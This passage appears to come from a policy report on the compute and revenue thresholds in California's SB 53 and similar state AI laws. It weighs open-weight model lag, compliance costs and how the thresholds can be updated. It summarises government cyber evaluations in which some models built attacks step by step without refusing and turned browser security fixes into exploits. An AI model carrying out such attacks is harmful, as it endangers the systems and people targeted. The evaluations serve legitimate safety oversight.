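On these numbers, a threshold of 10^26 would still be useful, since a quarter of the models above it are dangerous, compared with only 1 in 14 of those below it. If the shares were similar on both sides, compute would no longer separate dangerous models from the rest, and moving the threshold would not help. If nearly all the dangerous models were above some lower figure, such as 10^25, compute would still be a sound measure, but the threshold would be too high.

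Evaluators would have to repeat the same tests each year with new models, because the compute needed for each ability keeps falling. They would also have to include pairs of large models and their distilled copies. Anyone with enough computing power can test open-weight models, although their training compute is not always public. For closed models, evaluators would need the developer to provide access and disclose the compute, and neither state's law requires either.

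## Whether low revenue means low risk or limited means

The compute test decides whether a developer has any duties, and the revenue test decides whether those duties include publishing a safety framework. Exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue makes sense if their models are less dangerous or if they cannot afford the work. The evidence that their models are less dangerous has weakened since 2025. Some companies below the threshold cannot afford the work, but the best-funded ones can.

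### How far behind the low-revenue developers are

Most of the evidence concerns open-weight models because outsiders can test them freely. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from three Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). Z.ai's 2025 revenue was $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Moonshot's revenue also appears to be below $500 million, and DeepSeek's may be, depending on its affiliate's fees.

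Epoch AI measured the gap between open and closed models on its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The test was lenient toward open models, because it counted one as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamplings of the scores. Requiring the open model's central score to be higher lengthened the lag to six months.

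Epoch gives two reasons why even this may understate the gap. Leading companies do not always release their best models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers work harder at improving scores on public ones. A forum analysis, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 shows the same effect. CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and treated the models like students sitting an exam:

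probability of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimated each model's ability from its results, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7 per cent of the time. CAISI judged DeepSeek's model similar to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

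DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it knew the results, and some are private. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 81 per cent. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI had not published, they scored 44 and 78 per cent.

Cyberattacks are the only listed danger for which governments have published detailed comparisons. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports two kinds of test from July 2026. One consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The other was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to complete.

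On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the network attack, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind, and warns against applying either result to other abilities.

The table gives the main estimates. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a version of Epoch's index limited to cyber ability. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to reach earlier leading scores.

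| Source | Open-weight model | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months on short tasks, almost 7 on the network attack |
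| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber, short tasks | 5 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 93 days |

These sources disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. UK AISI earlier measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag has narrowed on its tests. Epoch's average rose slightly from three months, its figure for 2023 to October 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that the lag could reach nine months, because the United States had tightened access to rented chips and American companies had made their models harder to distil.

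Low revenue also does not reliably predict which open-weight models lag most. Amazon's revenue is more than 200 times the threshold, but on 3 December 2026 Raschka put its Ergo model 177 days behind the leaders, almost twice as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### What a lag of months implies

Suppose a leading company finds in January that its new model can help a novice carry out a catastrophic attack. It publishes how it tested the model and adds safeguards. On the estimates above, a developer with little revenue would have a comparable model sometime between April and September. Governments would have had those months to prepare, so the law would still give early warning despite the revenue test. But the second developer would not have to publish a framework, and if it released the weights, nobody could withdraw them.

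This has already happened with less dangerous abilities. In July 2026 the UK and US government institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The model completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Four publicly released closed models had already done so, the best in six or seven attempts out of ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network.

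The result is limited because the simulated network had no defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. On 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20. An attack on a small company also falls far short of the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that the laws count as a catastrophe.

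When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim.

GLM-5.2's safeguards did little to limit these abilities. The model refused most openly malicious requests, but CAISI found that it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so this is evidence of weaker refusals, not of biological expertise. There is no comparable measure of how far low-revenue developers lag in biology, the field where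 Anthropic first applied stricter safeguards.

### The test that excludes these models

The lag shows that a company with little revenue can build a capable model, but the revenue test isn't necessarily what exempts such companies. Epoch's data behind the four-month estimate include training compute for several of the models: about 4.4 × 10^24 operations for Z.ai's GLM-4.7, 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek's V3.2, and 5.8 × 10^24 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The legal threshold is at least 17 times higher than each of these figures, so removing the revenue test would not have given any of these models' developers a duty.

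Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on Epoch's index. xAI's Grok 4, for which Epoch speculatively estimates 5 × 10^26 operations, scores 147.4. The difference is well within the margin of error, so Moonshot apparently reached the same level about six and a half months later with roughly one eighty-sixth of the compute.

Epoch gives no compute figure for the newer models GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, and any of their successors might have passed 10^26 operations. If any did, the revenue test would leave its developer with only the lighter duties.

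### Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic is the best historical test of the revenue threshold. Its 2024 revenue was $386 million, so it would have owed only the lighter duties in 2025, the year it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

Anthropic did far more than that voluntarily, but the case contradicts the idea that a company with revenue below $500 million is unlikely to have a model that needs a framework. It also contradicts part of Anthropic's argument for the threshold, that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models.

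xAI is a second example, because its own sales in 2024 were almost certainly below $500 million too. The only two models above 10^26 operations on Epoch's mid-2025 list, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, therefore both came from companies that would have needed their affiliates' revenue to pass the threshold.

Some of the problem comes from using the preceding calendar year. Anthropic's run rate was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, or $83 million a month. To reach the year's total of $4,585 million from there at a steady rate, monthly revenue would have had to grow by about 25 per cent each month. Suppose the law had counted the latest 12 months instead. Dropping January and February 2024 at that year's monthly average of $32 million, the total at the end of February 2025 would have been:

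$386 million + $83 million + $104 million − (2 × $32 million) = $509 million.

On that assumption, Anthropic would have passed the threshold almost three months before it released Claude Opus 4. Under the actual rule, the full duties would not have applied until 1 January 2026. For a company growing that quickly, the calendar-year rule can delay those duties for longer than the four to eight months by which open-weight models trail the leading models.

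A company with slower revenue growth can stay below the threshold for years. CAISI reports that Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If that continues, its revenue will be about $210 million in 2026, $420 million in 2027 and $840 million in 2028, and Z.ai will not meet the revenue test until January 2029.

### What a safety framework costs

The other reason for the threshold is that small companies cannot afford to comply. Neither the sponsors of SB 53 nor Appenzeller and Perault give a figure for the cost of complying.

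Opponents of state AI laws cite compliance figures that concern other rules. *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (Richardson and Tanenblatt, 2026), by two members of the regulatory risk team at the law firm Dentons, describes PerceptIn, a self-driving start-up that budgeted $10,000 for compliance, paid more than $344,000 for each deployment project, and then went out of business. PerceptIn closed at about the end of November 2025, before SB 53's main duties began, and a self-driving company would be unlikely to train a frontier model.

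Their article also cites industry estimates that compliance adds about 17 per cent to the cost of AI systems, and an annual cost of nearly $16,000 for small businesses under California's privacy and cybersecurity rules. Neither figure measures the cost of a safety framework.

The article's most general evidence is a Harvard Kennedy School analysis in which a 200 per cent rise in fixed compliance costs cuts a start-up's operating margin from 13 per cent to minus 7. If revenue and other costs stay the same, the rise equals 20 per cent of revenue, so the start-up was already spending 10 per cent of its revenue on compliance. A company with $400 million in sales would have to spend $40 million a year on compliance to match that share. The analysis is strong evidence about small firms with heavy paperwork but weak evidence about an AI developer that can afford a training run of 10^26 operations.

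At advertised prices, ten attempts at UK AISI's simulated network attack would cost about $850 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $460 with GLM-5.2, which is very little compared with a $139 million training run. Most of the cost of safety work must come from designing the tests, hiring experts to judge the results and keeping the safeguards working.

The $5 million used as an illustration earlier would cover a year's work by ten specialists at $400,000 each, plus $1 million for outside assessors and computing. But neither law requires any specific test. At the same rate, two people could spend three months writing a short framework with few promises for about $200,000. The cost therefore depends mostly on how much a developer commits to, and a poorer company could legally publish a cheaper framework.

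Delaying a release can also cost a developer money. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A developer in a close race might lose customers during such a delay, but Z.ai, whose revenue is far below the threshold, evidently thought it could afford to wait.

### Money raised and money earned

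Revenue is a poor measure of what an AI developer can spend. Appenzeller and Perault, who favour a revenue test, concede that training is so expensive that even substantial revenue can overstate what a company has left for compliance, as when its costs exceed its sales. For developers below the threshold, the larger error is that revenue understates what they can spend, because investors pay for most of their work.

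If a framework cost $5 million a year, that would be one six-hundredth of the roughly $3 billion that Safe Superintelligence had raised by the spring of 2025. Z.ai's market value was $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by mid-July, more than 600 times its 2025 revenue. At the July value, Z.ai could raise about $6.5 million by selling new shares worth one ten-thousandth of its market value.

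The compute test already excludes start-ups without large investors, so the argument that low-revenue developers cannot afford a framework applies to few companies. If a company can spend $139 million on a training run, a $5 million framework adds less than 4 per cent to that cost. The argument is stronger for a developer that receives free computing, for example from a government or a sponsor, and so might have a frontier model but very little money. California's public computing cluster could eventually create such developers, and a revenue test would exempt them.

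### Whether companies would stay below $500 million

In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied how firms respond to size thresholds in France, where many labour laws apply only to firms with 50 or more employees. Many firms stop just short of 50. The researchers estimated that the laws were equivalent to a 2.3 per cent tax on labour, and that the total loss was 3.4 per cent of national income when wages could not fully adjust.

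*Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) studies a Spanish rule under which the tax authority monitors firms more closely once they report more than €6 million in revenue. Firms cluster just below that figure. This rule is a closer parallel to the AI laws. The clustering also shows that firms can change the revenue they report in response to a rule without changing the underlying business.

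A $500 million threshold should have a much weaker effect on AI developers. If the framework costs $5 million a year and a company keeps half of each extra dollar of sales after the cost of serving customers, staying below the threshold would be profitable only if it meant giving up less than $10 million in revenue. The incentive would therefore affect only companies that would otherwise finish the year between $500 million and $510 million. Z.ai's revenue was projected to rise from $420 million to $840 million, and Anthropic's rose from $386 million to $4,585 million. Neither would have gained by staying below the threshold, and investors who had paid for rapid growth would have objected.

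Changes in reporting are more plausible. A company near the threshold might send its December invoices in January if that would lower the year's revenue under its accounting rules. One that sells through cloud platforms might prefer to count only its own share of the price. Either step could postpone the duties by a year at almost no cost, though a company would have less reason to do this if its framework cost little. The affiliate rule prevents a company from staying under the threshold by dividing its sales among subsidiaries.

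### What compute alone would catch

If the laws dropped the revenue test and kept the compute test, every frontier developer would have to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers below $500 million in revenue now have only the lighter duties, and one that keeps its frontier model in-house doesn't even have to publish the basic transparency report. That report takes almost no extra work. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that a developer can include the required information in the model card, a document describing the model that many developers already publish.

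Z.ai's two releases show the difference, whether or not either model passed 10^26 operations. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it published no results for cyber ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, according to CAISI. For GLM-5.3, by mid-August, it had published scores on two cyber benchmarks and held back the weights for evaluation. Both releases would have been lawful under the lighter duties, and so would a return to the earlier practice with the next model. The framework duty would have required Z.ai to say in advance when it tests a model and what result would delay a release, and Z.ai could have been fined for departing from that.

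The number of developers this affects at the end of 2026 is unknown. No public estimate puts a model from a company with less than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates, above the compute threshold, so the revenue test may currently exempt nobody from writing a framework. A single training run could change that. A $139 million run would cost Z.ai about 0.2 per cent of its July market value, although export controls might make the chips harder to obtain than the money.

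## How the thresholds can be changed

If a company such as Z.ai trained a model above 10^26 operations, only the California legislature could lower the revenue threshold in response, by passing a new law. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. The duties in these laws suit a changing technology because each developer reviews its own framework every year, but the thresholds that determine who has those duties suit it less well because they are fixed in statute.

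### The power that California removed

California lawmakers twice planned a more flexible approach. Under SB 1047, for example, the Government Operations Agency would have updated the definition of a covered model every year by regulation, subject to a new board's approval, according to the Legislature's digest of the bill.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have given a similar job to the Attorney General. Its definition of a "large developer", based on 10^26 operations, would have applied until 1 January 2027. After that, the Attorney General would have defined the term by regulation, with the old definition staying in force until a regulation was ready. The Attorney General would have revised the definition every year after hearing from academics, companies, open-source developers and government bodies. Each revision would also have had to take account of thresholds in federal and international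 rules, such as the European Union's 10^25 operations.

The draft also set practical criteria, according to a summary by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A developer should be able to tell whether the law covers it before it trains or deploys a model, the calculation should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the result. The table applies these criteria to the main proposed measures.

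| Measure | Known before training? | Simple? | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, for a planned run | Mostly, apart from fine-tuning and counting methods | Only roughly |
| Revenue, including affiliates | Yes, once the year's accounts are closed | Mostly, unless control is in dispute | Yes, for listed companies |
| Research spending | Yes, from the budget | No, for groups with other AI work | Rarely |
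| Scores on ability tests | No | No | Yes, for open-weight models |

An Attorney General who followed these criteria would probably have kept compute and revenue as the measures and changed only the numbers, because the criteria favour measures that are easy to administer and don't cover how closely a measure tracks risk. Arnold and Bernardo had noticed the same omission in the expert group's draft report, which named much the same three considerations. They wanted to add how well a measure tracks risk, how hard it is to evade, how clear it is and how easily it adapts.

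Under one clause in the Californian law, the Attorney General could not extend the rules to developers that had fewer resources or were well behind the frontier unless the legislature passed a new law. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compares this clause with the European power to designate individual models. Its paper *Toward a Federal Framework* calls the Californian version slower but more democratic. The comparison is generous, because the clause gave the Attorney General no power to designate anyone.

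Wiener removed the whole power in September 2025 in response to opposition to the bill. The list of changes in the California Assembly's analysis does not include the opponents' reasons.

Arnold and Bernardo had warned in April 2025 that this might happen. They called updating perhaps the most important element of an AI policy, because any fixed threshold will become obsolete, and predicted that legislators would leave it out unless someone championed it. They cited SB 1047 as an example, wrongly stating that its final draft allowed only an adjustment for inflation, when the bill's digest describes yearly regulations. Their prediction was more accurate. The July draft of SB 53 already had most of the safeguards they recommended, and Wiener still removed the power to update the thresholds, which suggests that careful drafting was not enough to win over the bill's opponents.

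### The Department of Technology's first report

Each year the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether the act's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer need changing, and in what way. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, lists a due date for every year after that and no end date. As of August 2026, the register showed no filing.

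The California Department of Technology will consider only public comments received through its online form before 1 June 2026, according to *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, its page about the review. The British and American government tests of Kimi K3 took place in July, too late to be cited in those comments. However, the department must also assess recent evidence itself, and can take the tests into account if it chooses.

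The department can recommend changing what the thresholds measure as well as their values. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advised lawmakers to make sure they could replace both. Mondaq's legal summary, *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, says the expert group considered benchmark performance and the number of commercial users alongside compute. The department could therefore suggest a test based on what a model can do, or a clear rule for companies that fine-tune someone else's model. It could bring in specialised biological models only indirectly, by proposing a definition of "frontier model" that does not depend on the term "foundation model", because that term is not on the list of definitions to review.

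The department will have little hard evidence about compute, and outside estimates change. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list put GPT-4.5 below the threshold. CSIS, which consulted Epoch's tracker in May 2026, counts GPT-4.5 among three models above the threshold, though the model was not retrained in between.

Two other yearly reports should help legislators a little. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must summarise the critical safety incidents that developers have reported. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from whistleblowers, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets or public safety, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Neither is likely to reveal much about smaller models, because developers do not have to report incidents involving them.

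The larger problem is delay. Suppose the department recommends a lower compute threshold in January 2027 and the legislature passes it that autumn. An ordinary California law takes effect on the following 1 January, so the new threshold would apply from January 2028, 19 months after the consultation closed. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, then over that period it falls by a factor of:

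6^(19 ÷ 12) ≈ 17.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the factor is about 6. A threshold chosen in June 2026 to catch models with a particular dangerous ability would be 6 to 17 times too high on the day it took effect. A threshold set that month to follow the frontier would instead be about nine times too low, because the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year.

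Legislators could shorten the delay with an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. They could also write a schedule into the law, for example by dividing the threshold by three every January. But Ho and colleagues' range for the yearly factor is 1 to 50, so a schedule could become inaccurate as quickly as a fixed threshold. A yearly regulation would have reduced the delay without anyone having to guess the rate in advance.

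Reason Foundation writes that it is not yet clear whether the department can persuade the legislature to change the threshold. The law does not require legislators to vote on the department's recommendations or respond to them.

### Changes from outside the review

The thresholds could also come up for discussion sooner through the recommendations that California Governor Newsom published on 18 November, which drew on a group of experts he had convened in September. He proposed baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing, and a power to order an emergency shutdown. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

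None of the headline recommendations gives a new compute or revenue figure, and the descriptions of who would be covered differ. The governor's announcement refers to "all AI developers", while Jefferson Public Radio reports that developers of large AI systems would have to show they can shut down their models. If the baseline standards applied to all developers, a two-person start-up would have to meet them, and the current thresholds would determine only who must also publish a framework. If legislators thought that too burdensome, they would need a new threshold and would have to debate again where to set it.

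One proposal would let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their successors without human input. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast about global risks and supports the plan, describes the power as a cap on how much computing a company may devote to having AIs do AI research (Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*). Such a cap would apply to the computing used for that research, whatever the size of any one model. A developer that kept every training run at 9 × 10^25 operations would fall outside today's laws but could still come under the cap.

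None of this is law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Wiblin notes that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. That is enough to pass an urgency bill if they vote together.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, whose guide to implementing SB 53 came out eight days before the governor's recommendations, also write that California should go further than the act. In their summary they ask the state to strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and respond to recursive self-improvement. They do not ask for a new threshold there, although they describe the choice of which companies to cover as one of the early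 decisions with lasting effects. Some contributors to the guide have since joined organisations with a stake in these decisions, including Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.

California voters could also change the rules. The state's Legislative Analyst's Office, which reviews proposed ballot measures, describes one that would create an independent commission to regulate "frontier AI companies". The measure would define these companies by whether they do substantial AI research in California and by thresholds for factors such as valuation.

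### New York and Illinois

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the state's act. It can't change the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, because the legislature wrote both into the act, and an agency may fill gaps in a statute but not override it.

The office could still change who is covered by filling the gaps in the act. For example, if it told developers to count a chip's combined multiply-and-add step as one operation, some could use up to twice as much computing before the act covered them. It could also specify whether generating synthetic data counts, what control means for an affiliate, and whether a developer that sells through a cloud company must count the full price as revenue. A company that lost its exemption this way could ask a court to decide whether the office had gone beyond interpreting the act.

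Illinois's SB 315 uses the same two figures, so a state agency could change them only if the act expressly gave it that power. The state's independent audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's late 2026 legal briefing, *United States*. The audits test whether covered developers comply, so they will not identify dangerous models from companies outside the law.

### If one state moves alone

A single state can widen coverage but cannot narrow it. If California lowered its compute threshold to 10^25 operations while New York and Illinois left theirs unchanged, a company with $700 million in revenue and a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations would have to publish a safety framework in California. New Yorkers could read the framework on the company's website, but New York could not fine the company for departing from it, and the company would not have to register there.

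If California raised its threshold to 10^27 operations to keep up with the largest models, a company with the same revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would no longer owe a framework there. It would still owe one in New York and Illinois, so it would avoid little more than some reporting. Companies that want a higher threshold therefore need to persuade every state that has one, while campaigners for a lower threshold need to persuade only one state that most developers cannot realistically leave.

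If one state changed its thresholds alone, developers would have to work out their status separately in each state. New York dropped its training-cost test largely to avoid that. Reason Foundation argues that a flexible scope would help keep state rules consistent, presumably because agencies can adjust their rules together more easily than legislatures can. At present, each state that adopts the thresholds adds another legislature to any coordinated change. CSIS reports that a Massachusetts bill, S. 2630, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. If it passes, four legislatures would have to vote on any change to keep the thresholds identical.

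### What Washington could do

Congress could replace the state thresholds with a national one. CSIS traces federal efforts to limit state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on them but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with onerous ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a light-touch law overriding present and future state laws.

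The order does not itself cancel any state's thresholds. Federal rules on frontier models have so far been voluntary. Another order, from June 2026, lets companies choose to give the government access to their models before release, so it does not need a threshold. Several bipartisan bills would require audits, incident reports and testing before deployment, according to Tam, but none has become law.

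If Congress adopted thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue but let states set stricter ones, California could lower its own figures whenever it had better evidence. If Congress barred states from setting different thresholds, every correction would need a new federal law or a federal agency with the power to act. The ARI paper opposes copying SB 53 as the national standard, mainly because of its weak verification, and quotes Newsom's own assessment that the act "does a little, not enough".

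CSIS advises lawmakers to keep the ability to update a compute threshold, because they cannot know whether it will need to rise or fall. Raising it to 10^27 operations would be justified if models trained with more than 10^26 ran for months without a serious incident, but it might need to fall if better methods gave smaller models frontier abilities. CSIS also wants federal lawmakers to learn from the states' experiments before settling on a national rule.

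CSIS's suggestion for Michigan is weaker. Michigan's bill covers some cheap models through a test of $5 million in compute spending, and CSIS proposes that the sponsors consider replacing this test with the clause that California abandoned. The spending test might cover a dangerous small developer immediately, whereas the clause would require a new law first.

The new Congress makes a federal override of the state laws less likely. Wiblin reports that nobody in Washington expects one before the current session ends. In January the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Even with every Democrat in favor, a strong AI bill would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republicans in the House. Wiblin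 thinks it would be hard to win that many Republicans without weakening the bill, though Congress could attach some AI rules to spending bills that the president has to sign. He considers a court challenge a bigger threat to California's rules than an act of Congress.
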